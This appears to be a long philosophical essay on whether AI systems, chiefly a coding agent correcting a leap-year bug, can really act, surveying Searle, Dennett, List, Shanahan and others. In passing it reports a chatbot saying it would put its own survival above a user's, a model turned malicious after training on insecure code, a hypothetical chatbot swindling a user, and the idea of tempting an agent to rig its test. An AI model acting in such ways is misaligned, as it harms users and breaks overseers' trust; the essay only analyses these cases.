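In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down, and asked why a simulation of understanding should be any different. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never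 enough for understanding. He thought a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but only if it had the brain's causal powers. Applied to action, the argument would be that a program can go through all the steps of fixing a bug without intending to fix it.

Simulating an activity is sometimes the same as doing it. A program that simulates a waiter adding up a bill and gets the right total has added up the bill. A computer's chess move puts its opponent in check just as a person's would. A proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

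A simulation of a thing is also an instance of it if it reproduces whatever makes the thing what it is. Nothing burns in a computer model of a fire, so the model is not a fire. But a process counts as addition if it gets from the right numbers to the right total, so a good simulation of adding does add.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a calculator produces mere marks, and that we get answers from it by pretending that it is answering our questions. One might therefore object that not even a calculator really calculates. Even if Mallory is right, a customer whose restaurant bill is added up on a calculator still owes the total it displays. But a correct total doesn't show that the calculator did anything in the sense in which a waiter does, so whether a machine acts is a separate question from whether its result is correct.

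On the standard theory, an action needs the right mental causes. If functionalists are right that a state is an intention because of the role it plays, a program with states that play this role would really act, just as a program that simulates addition really adds. If only a conscious being can have intentions, as Himma holds, or only a living one, simulating action is not enough for acting, just as simulating a fire does not burn anything.

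How much the simulation copies also matters. A machine that replays a grandmaster's recorded game makes legal moves, but it isn't choosing them, and it can't choose a reply once its opponent departs from the recording. A chess program that compares positions copies something of how a player chooses. Engineers train language models on human writing, so a model could conceivably reproduce the writing without anything like the thinking behind it. But reproducing some of that thinking may be the best way to predict what a person will write next. We can't tell which has happened from the training method alone.

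### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor. Before the user's first message, the software inserts hidden text that sets a scene, which might be a conversation between a user and a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, with a few sample lines. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, so it writes what such an assistant would say. On this account, the wish to help belongs to the character rather than to the model playing it.

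In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this answer to the model's training rather than to a wish to survive. The model had learned from a huge amount of text in which people, and robots in science fiction, say such things when threatened.

They add that the chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who is playing fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may have picked nothing and only be giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In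 the same way, they think, the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

They conclude that a chatbot acts, but not for itself, and that the underlying model has no agency, beliefs or goals. In their view, no hidden self with its own agenda plays the characters, so it is "role-play all the way down".

On this account, the failing-test agent's plan is just more text that fits the role it is playing. But the game of twenty questions doesn't show that the agent has no plan. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could easily solve the problem by writing its object in a hidden note, and the failing-test agent does something similar when it writes down its plan.

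They also limit their account to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the account applies after reinforcement learning, which might start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters. The model in the failing-test agent has had further training.

### Chatbots as fictional characters

Mallory also treats chatbots as characters, but focuses on what their users are doing. He borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that fiction is a game of make-believe in which real objects serve as props. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, and it doesn't matter what the banana farmer intended. Mallory thinks a chatbot's words are props too. They are literally meaningless, since nobody means anything by them, but within the game they are questions and answers from a fictional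 speaker.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which played a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was alarmed and wrote of "delusional thinking". Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had believed the therapist was a person, she would presumably have thought that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. He compares her to someone who cries at a death on stage.

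This explains well how people can talk to a machine without being fooled by it, but it doesn't show that the machine has no beliefs or intentions. Mallory himself separates whether a chatbot's text means anything from whether its network represents anything, and he says his theory is only about chatbots that existed when he wrote.

Chatbots also differ from ordinary fictional characters. *The Lord of the Rings* may move you, but Frodo can't reply to you, whereas a language model responds to your particular words. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* concludes that we should call language models virtual rather than fictional. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make a related point about the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If Chuck's brother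 joined him on the island and each separately predicted what Wilson would do next, we would have no reason to expect their predictions to match. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request.

The failing-test agent is even less like Wilson, because it doesn't need anyone to imagine anything. The programmer can go to lunch after typing her instruction, and the agent will still find and edit the second file.

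### Hattiangadi's denial

Hattiangadi holds that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and her position doesn't depend on role play or make-believe. According to Facal, she told the IVADO symposium that behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has the capacities that make agency possible. She also questioned the assumption that agency will automatically come with greater intelligence. She is less worried that these systems will become agents than that people will treat them as agents and trust them when they shouldn't.

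Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a similar view about language in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. If they are right, the agent's sentence about February is not a claim about February, even though a programmer who reads it will learn something true.

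At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a position in between. It argues that our habit of crediting language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires gives some reason to think they have them, though other evidence could defeat that reason. It is much more cautious about crediting them with consciousness.

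More conversation with the machines is unlikely to settle this. Cappelen and Dever say that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. That is possible, and Hattiangadi is right that resemblance isn't enough. But calling language models statistical systems that reproduce patterns doesn't settle the matter, just as calling a brain a mass of cells exchanging chemical and electrical signals doesn't tell us whether it contains any beliefs, though both descriptions are true. Hattiangadi's claim needs evidence about what the network's states do.

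Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks no such evidence could be enough to make a machine a participant in our practices. He argues that making a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to what you said. At present people do all the challenging and bear all the responsibility, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. This is plausible for promises and assertions but less so for action in general, because a cat stalking a bird is acting without a place in any such practice.

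### The actor and the wallet

The agent's edit changes the delivery date shown to a customer who orders on 28 February. This effect is as real as if a person had typed the change. So anyone who says the agent only simulates acting must mean that the cause lacks something.

Suppose an actor playing a pickpocket lifts a prop wallet from another actor's coat. He steals nothing. But suppose that one night, still in character, he goes into the audience, takes a spectator's real wallet and keeps it. He can't defend himself by saying that the greed belonged to the character. He took the wallet because he wanted to give a striking performance or wanted the money. Even when someone does something because he is playing a part, he has still done it.

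Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about harm. If a chatbot with access to email tricks you into sending money to a real account, you lose the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. They say that once role play has real effects, the distinction between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". It may be moot if we only want to protect people, but real harm doesn't show that the chatbot has agency, since a landslide also does real damage without acting.

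The obvious weakness in the comparison with the actor is that he has aims of his own. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is anything comparable behind a chatbot's characters. If they are right, it is unclear what it means to say that a chatbot is "only playing" a character. We say that the actor is only playing a pickpocket because his own beliefs and desires explain what he does better than the pickpocket's would. For example, if the fire alarm rings, he stops acting and leaves.

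Keeling and Street illustrate this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a servile bard. Callum can predict what the queen will say from what she wants, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to have fun and her ideas about the queen. The players' minds also explain what happens when one of them steps out of the game to complain about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds of their own. Keeling and Street think chatbots are different because the model has no coherent mind that plays the character as Roberta plays the queen. Assuming that to have a mind is to be predictable from wants and beliefs, they conclude that the chatbot's character plausibly has one.

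That conclusion doesn't follow without their assumption, since there might be no mind there. A puppet thief has no actor inside it and no aims, because the puppeteer controls its every movement. Nobody controls the failing-test agent that way. The programmer doesn't know there is a second table of month lengths until the agent finds it, so something in the program directs the search to that file. If a state that represents a passing test directs the search, it matters little that the state came from learning to write like a programmer, just as it matters little where the violinist got her love of music. If no such state directs it, the agent isn't acting on an intention, and we don't need the idea of role play to explain why.

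### Who would the agent be?

If something acts when the file changes, we should be able to say what it is, but "the AI agent" could refer to several things. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses most of them in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets him ask what they are without first deciding whether their beliefs are real.

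*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his candidates for the thing we talk to, and his tests for them. The thing should actually process our words and produce the replies, and it should last through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones we credit it with when we theorise about it. It should also be a single, unified system.

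The trained network is the simplest candidate for the agent, but a poor one because, as a set of numbers, it is abstract and doesn't change while the agent works. The same network may also be fixing a bug in a shop's software in one conversation and writing love poems in another, so no coherent set of aims would fit everything it produces. A particular machine is a poor candidate too, although it is physical. A data centre in New York may process one step of a conversation and one in Texas the next, while each machine handles many conversations at once. If the hardware were the agent, several agents would have fixed the bug without knowing about each other.

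These facts lead Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to reject all these candidates. He thinks the companion who seems to be there throughout a conversation is an illusion, because only the written record connects one step to the next. Chalmers replies by comparing the thing we talk to with a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also runs on machines around the world. We can add things to the cart and find them there later, wherever the machines are.

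Beckmann and Butlin also think that Birch overlooks how much carries over from one fragment of text to the next. As the network processes each fragment, it stores intermediate results and uses them to produce later fragments. In one fairly small model, predicting what comes after the first hundred or so fragments draws on 64,000 links to these earlier results. If the conversation moves to another machine running the same network, that machine usually reprocesses the text and rebuilds almost exactly the same results. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the network as it runs in one conversation, wherever the processing happens, over Chalmers's other candidates.

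Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which can survive a change of network. Suppose the software hands the failing-test agent's work to a cheaper model after the first edit. On Chalmers's view the same agent carries on, while on Beckmann and Butlin's a new one takes over, because the cheaper model can't use the old model's stored results and has to form its own from the text. A plan that the old model had formed but not yet written down might be lost. The failing-test agent would lose less than most because it writes its plans down. But when a person hands over work with good notes, we don't think the colleague who takes over is the same person.

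Since 2023, the character has become a more serious candidate for agency. Beckmann and Butlin describe a theory by Marks and colleagues (2026), on which a model first learns to play many characters, and further training then makes one of them, the helpful assistant, its usual role. Some evidence suggests that such characters are more than a style of writing. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to give malicious advice and express hatred of humanity when asked about unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on a villain's character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost, and recorded the activity inside each network. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the characters, and the main dimension was how far a character was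 from the usual assistant. When the researchers shifted a model's activity along that dimension, it described itself differently. One model playing an engineer admitted, when asked, that it was a language model, but denied this after the shift.

Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously two further views, on which the mind is a persona (a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits) either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. If the persona spans all of them, one assistant is repairing thousands of programmers' code at once, without knowing in any conversation about the others. If it belongs to one conversation, a change of character means a change of agent. But a comment in the shop's code might push the model into talking like a pirate halfway through the job, while it keeps the same plan. It would be more natural to say that the same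 agent now talks like a pirate than that a new agent has replaced it.

In Keeling and Street's version, the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each form a picture of the other. The character can therefore survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes over the role. But this account fits a chatbot better than it fits the failing-test agent, whose user typed one sentence and had no further exchange with it.

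Chalmers asks what we talk to, so his candidates don't include the tools. For something that edits files, an obvious candidate is the whole program: the running model, its text, the loop and the tools. The network chooses which file to open but needs the rest of the program to open it. Some of Searle's critics said that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Editing a file is an easier case than understanding Chinese, because nobody doubts that the whole program can do it.

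On this view, it is hard to say where the program ends. If the software that runs the tests is part of the agent, perhaps the shop's computer is too, and even the programmer if the agent has to ask her permission before each edit. But a carpenter's saw isn't part of the carpenter, so we could count only the parts that steer the work (the running model, its text and the loop) and treat the rest as tools. That is close to Chalmers's thread with a loop attached, and it gives a sensible answer for a single job but is less helpful afterwards. If the agent promises never to edit the tests and the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the new conversation may have nothing in common with the old one except the network, the character and a line in a file of notes.

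## Agency as what best explains behaviour

A programmer watching the failing-test agent might think, "it's seen the error message and it wants the test to pass, so now it'll open the second file", usually without wondering whether the agent is the network, the loop or the character. If predictions like this keep coming true, some philosophers and computer scientists would say that their success is the best sign of agency, or even that agency is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

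### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways an opponent could try to predict a chess computer's next move. One is the physical stance, in which she would work out the move by tracing the effects of electricity through the machine. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

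A person predicting a chess computer's next move from the design stance ignores the electricity and follows the program's instructions, assuming that everything works as designed. From the intentional stance, she ignores the instructions too. She assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and she expects the most rational move given that goal and information. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

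The intentional stance often can't predict a chess player's exact move, but it can rule out many moves, because in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering.

To take the intentional stance towards something, we credit it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and what it has had a chance to find out, and then work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The failing-test agent has an error message pointing to a second table of month lengths, so we expect it to open the file containing that table and not the one with the shop's logo. We could hardly make this prediction by doing the network's arithmetic ourselves.

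In 1971 Dennett said only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer works and that the decision to do so is "pragmatic", leaving open whether it really has them. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and voluminously predict from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

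Treating people, animals and computers as having beliefs and desires often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting. Dennett uses this point to answer the objection that everything might seem to qualify as an agent, even a lectern. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and made up its beliefs to fit, so we learn nothing new by describing it this way.

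### Evidence of agency

Christian List, who argued together with Philip Pettit that companies can be agents, thinks Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that if treating a system as an agent best explains its behaviour, that is evidence that it is an agent, but isn't what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think its explanatory success is what makes it real.

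On List's view, a system could look like an agent from the intentional stance and not be one, because evidence can mislead, just as someone can have a driving licence and be unable to drive. On Dennett's 1981 view, however, a system that fully passed the intentional-stance test must have beliefs.

List says that a system has free will, in a practically useful sense, if it meets three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He doesn't claim that any current AI system meets all three, although he thinks we have good reasons to view many as having intentional agency.

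Hattiangadi thinks language models fail the first condition, acting on beliefs and desires. List mentions another reason for doubt, that they can give different users inconsistent answers. He borrows a reply from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help a person get from Prague to Toronto. Whether training has produced beliefs is then largely an empirical question, which experiments on the networks' inner states can address.

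Causal control means that these states, and not just the low-level workings of the system, make the difference to what it does. For a person's mental state to be what List calls a difference-making cause of her action, two things must be true:

1. If she did not have that mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

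His example is raising his arm to vote in a committee. He wouldn't raise it if he didn't intend to vote "yes", and with that intention he would still raise it if, say, he were sitting in a different chair.

Suppose the failing-test agent has some inner state that amounts to a plan to correct the second table. The plan controls the edit if it meets two conditions. The first is that the agent wouldn't have corrected the table without the plan. The second is that, given the plan, the agent would still have corrected the table if the programmer had worded her instruction differently or the file had had another name. The exact pattern of activity in the network just before the edit meets the first condition less well. If a few of the numbers had been very slightly different, that exact pattern would not have occurred, but the agent would probably have made the same edit. So the plan could explain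 the edit better than the exact pattern does, even though the plan exists only because the network is in some such pattern.

The programmer could test part of this by deleting the sentence about the second table from the agent's running text. If the agent then did something else, the written plan had been affecting its behaviour. If it corrected the table anyway, the result would be harder to interpret, because the sentence might never have mattered, or the network might have worked out the plan again from the error message.

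Language models seem more likely to fail the second test. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that they may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. If moving a comma in the prompt would have made the agent leave the table alone, its plan was not really controlling what it did.

List's two tests also help with Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man unnerved him so much that his grip loosened. The wish fails the second test because it might not have had that effect on a calmer day. But if such a wish always unnerved a climber this much, it would pass both tests, even though he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose.

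### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

List argues that when we explain what someone did by her beliefs and goals, we assume that she had more than one option, considered them in light of her goals and chose one on that basis. Economists assume this about shoppers, and political scientists about voters. We also tend to ask why someone did one thing rather than another. If the programmer asks why the agent edited the second file rather than the test, she treats both edits as options it had.

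But an ordinary computer program seems to have no options. Given its exact state and its input, only one thing can happen next. (Language models usually pick each fragment of text partly at random, but engineers can switch that off, and a random pick isn't obviously a choice anyway.)

List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. At the lowest level, a description of the failing-test agent includes every operation in the computer's circuits, and only one next step fits it. At the level of agency, we might say that the agent wants the test to pass and believes that the second table is wrong. A vast number of exact states of the computer fit that description. Some would lead the agent to correct the table, others to replace both tables with a standard calendar function, and others to ask the programmer what she would prefer. Several next steps are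 therefore possible at the level of agency, although each exact state leads to only one.

A critic could say that this confuses possibility with ignorance. Describing a pack of cards only as shuffled leaves open which card is on top, but the order of the pack has already settled it. List would deny that the agent's case is like this. Our best explanations of what agents do are at the level of beliefs and goals, and he thinks those explanations can be complete at that level and still leave several outcomes open.

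That is a reasonable account of how we explain choices, but even things that don't choose can have alternatives of this kind. A description of the weather in terms of temperature and pressure may leave open whether it will rain tomorrow, even if the exact positions of the molecules determine it. The weather doesn't choose, because nothing in it considers the options in light of a goal. So whether the failing-test agent chooses depends mostly on whether it meets the condition of intentional agency.

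List doesn't think a choice has to be unpredictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. He also thinks that free will doesn't require consciousness and isn't enough for moral responsibility. He suggests that an AI system that does nothing until someone types an instruction is a bit like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

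### The thermostat problem

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. This worries many readers, because if even a thermostat has beliefs, it is not impressive for the failing-test agent to have them.

He replies that the thermostat has beliefs only in a very thin sense. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about the temperature of this room only because someone has connected it to this boiler.

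Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. He also has it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, until in practice only one interpretation of its states makes sense. He is then happy to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. The failing-test agent is nearer this end of the scale, because a state that links an error message, a rule about leap years and a correction to a calendar could hardly be about the speed of a train.

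In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett excludes thermostats in a different way, using what he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. A physiologist describing the mechanisms involved would probably find no feature that they all share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. These behaviours belong together because they are all ways of getting food. A simple thermostat needs no such unifying explanation, because a single mechanism connects the temperature to the switch.

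List is stricter. He thinks we should credit something with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do, which rules out both the thermostat and a chess computer. He describes the chess computer as just a system that follows a fixed rule from each board position to the next. This is convincing about the thermostat, whose rule fits in a sentence. But nobody could write out a good chess program's rule position by position. The only short way to state it is that the program picks whichever move scores best, and that brings back the idea of choosing in pursuit of a goal, as List admits someone might argue. A chess program may therefore be a modest sort of agent by his own standard.

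*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, proposes an experimental test for agency instead of a judgement about explanations. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm does qualify, since it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

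Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it heads for three times out of four and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Its chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

Heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

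Heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. It counts as an agent because it adapts when the effects of its movements change.

The same method can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters made the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ended up, further changes to the ice would no longer affect its choice. That would show that the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

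If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got too cold, and would leave it on as the room got colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent under this test. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, where the training process would adapt to a changed world but the trained policy generally would not. This somewhat supports the instrument view, since it locates much of a simple machine's goal-directedness in the people or processes that made it.

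The failing-test agent is a harder case. Suppose the edit command starts saving changes to a copy of the file instead of the original. The agent might reread the original, find the old table still there and try a different command. It has then changed its policy if "policy" means its rule for how to change files, but not if it means the network's rule for turning a stretch of text into the next fragment. The network stopped changing when training ended, so that rule is the same and only the text it receives is different.

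### Whether agency is up to the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) begin with the 2009 account, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of what it does and has goals or norms. They list the ability to adapt as a separate condition. They argue that we can't say whether a system meets any of these conditions until we have made some further decision, and they call the set of these decisions a reference frame.

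Their argument about adaptation fits the failing-test agent well. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. We can also draw the boundary of an agent in different places, counting a stick as part of the person using it or as part of her surroundings. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on the model we use too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method may wrongly label an effect of a decision as a decision if researchers leave the original decision out of the model.

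Goals are the most worrying case. A broken thermostat stuck on a setting of 20 degrees behaves exactly as it would if its goal were to give that setting. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A reward function that gives zero points for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. We need a further principle to rule out trivial goals like these, and Abel and colleagues say the choice of principle is arbitrary.

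Even if agency depends on the frame, it need not be up to the observer. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, and both are matters of fact. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between them by how well they help us predict and explain, which would presumably rule out a frame that treats the lectern as an agent. They haven't yet formally proved their claim or defined a frame exactly. Defenders of the 2009 account could also answer that a cell produces its own membrane, so at least one boundary exists whether or not anyone draws it.

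Dennett faced an older version of the charge from Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps from their point of view we have no beliefs.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

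In another of his examples, a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who couldn't see people as having beliefs and plans. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour doesn't depend on our choice.

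Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in science. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more demanding test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. When the pattern is really there, a short computer program can work out the interpretation. A program could perhaps interpret raindrops falling on a roof as a game of chess, but it would have to contain most of the game already.

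Dennett accepts that some questions about what a system believes or wants may have no answer. Two interpretations might predict someone's behaviour equally well, and then nothing would make one of them right and the other wrong. So far, "it wants the test to pass" and "it wants customers to get the right date" predict the same edits from the failing-test agent. But the programmer could distinguish between them by giving the agent an easy way to rig the test.

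### A giant lookup table

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can carry on a sensible conversation without thinking, and which he thought was about as intelligent as a toaster. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When you type something, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line.

We can imagine similarly replacing the failing-test agent's network with a table that has a row for every text the network could receive, where each row gives the fragment the network would produce next. The new system would fix the shop's bug in the same way. It would even get round a faulty edit command, because the table also has a row for the text that includes that command. Every prediction we could make from the intentional stance would still come true. But the table only matches a text to a row and returns what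 is written there, which doesn't look like planning or choosing.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's table. With 50,000 possible fragments, there are about 10^470 possible texts just 100 fragments long, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argued that his apparently shallow test puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer", since a thing needs a complex inner organisation to be predictable in such rich detail. This is a good answer for the machines we actually meet. The failing-test agent's network is far too small to be such a table, so it must work out most of its outputs in some other way. But the reply doesn't meet Block's objection in principle, because the table would be a true believer by the 1981 definition if it existed.

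It also matters how the rows got their contents. If they filled up by pure chance, the table is like the rock that happens to fit the pipe. If someone wrote them, and would have written something else if the tools had worked differently, Kenton and colleagues can say that the table and its author together make up an agent. The author would then have done the choosing when writing the rows. That seems right about the table, but it doesn't distinguish the table from the failing-test agent's network, which is also the fixed product of an earlier process.

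List has the best reply, because he treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, and our knowledge of how the giant table works outweighs that evidence. His condition of causal control also helps to identify what the table lacks. If the failing-test agent believes that the second table of month lengths is wrong, that one belief may help to produce its plan, its edit and its final report, and all three would be different without it. In the giant table, the plan, the edit and the report come from separate rows, and erasing one row leaves the others unchanged.

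But this reply has a drawback. The giant table would do whatever the failing-test agent would do in every situation either could face. So if the agent acts and the table doesn't, no behavioural test could show the difference, and we would have to find out how the network arrives at its edits.

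## Minimal and graded accounts of machine agency

To find out how the failing-test agent's network arrives at its edits, we first have to decide what to look for. Philosophers who hold the standard theory will look for beliefs, desires and intentions. Others think a machine can really act without anything like a human mind, either because it passes a fairly modest test for agency or because agency comes in several kinds and degrees.

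### Interactive, autonomous and adaptable

Floridi and Sanders's 2004 test for agency is modest enough that an octopus's arm passes it. Its three criteria are defined in terms of changes of state and don't require beliefs or feelings. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if what happens to it can change the rules by which its state changes.

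Whether a system meets the three criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A programmer who watches the failing-test agent's screen for ten minutes sees it change its next step in response to an error message, go on to another edit without anyone typing anything, and drop one approach for another. At that level, the agent meets all three criteria. An engineer who considers only the network sees a fixed rule, with nothing happening between inputs. At that level, the network responds to its input but is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

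Maud van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, thinks the notion of an agent behind this test is too broad. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier points out that Floridi and Sanders first describe an agent as anything that starts a change in its surroundings, and that they accept this covers both a man and an earthquake. "Agent" would then mean little more than "cause".

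The three criteria exclude the earthquake because it doesn't change the rules it follows. A river is harder to exclude. It swells when it rains, keeps shifting its banks between storms, and changes how it will respond to the next storm by cutting a new channel. Someone who watched it for a century might think it met all three criteria, even though it isn't trying to do anything. The criteria require a system to change the rules it follows, but not to get better at anything.

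### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) comes closer to the missing requirement in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He writes that a sea wave makes a difference to the world but can't learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT can improve, partly through reinforcement learning. Floridi doesn't think ChatGPT reasons or understands, because it works on the form of texts, not their meaning. He concludes that people have created a new kind of agency, one that succeeds at tasks without intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later talk, reports that he advises people to stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are.

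Van Lier objects that this ignores the people involved. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and correct it, which takes understanding. In her view, the person and the language model produce the text together, with the person in charge, and she uses Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency to describe them. If the agent is the pair, it has intelligence, because it includes a thinking person.

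That describes someone coaxing an essay out of a chatbot well, but it fits the failing-test agent less well. The programmer typed one sentence, and the agent tried again because of the test result, not her judgement. Human intelligence did go into the test, the shop's code and the text used to train the network. But a human programmer also relies on the intelligence of teachers and textbook authors, and we don't say that they fixed the bug with her.

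Floridi's claim about intelligence is more doubtful than his claim about agency. In one of his examples, from January 2023, ChatGPT failed to work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. An agent that traces a wrong delivery date to a second table of month lengths is doing something we would ordinarily call intelligent. Floridi can answer that it still handles only the form of the text, but then his thesis relies on much the same disputed claim as Hattiangadi's denial that language models have beliefs.

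### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system is an agent only if it has learned to do things because of what they lead to. A river is not an agent by this criterion, since it doesn't change course because of anything it gains by doing so. On his account, whether a machine is an agent depends on which of two ways it was trained.

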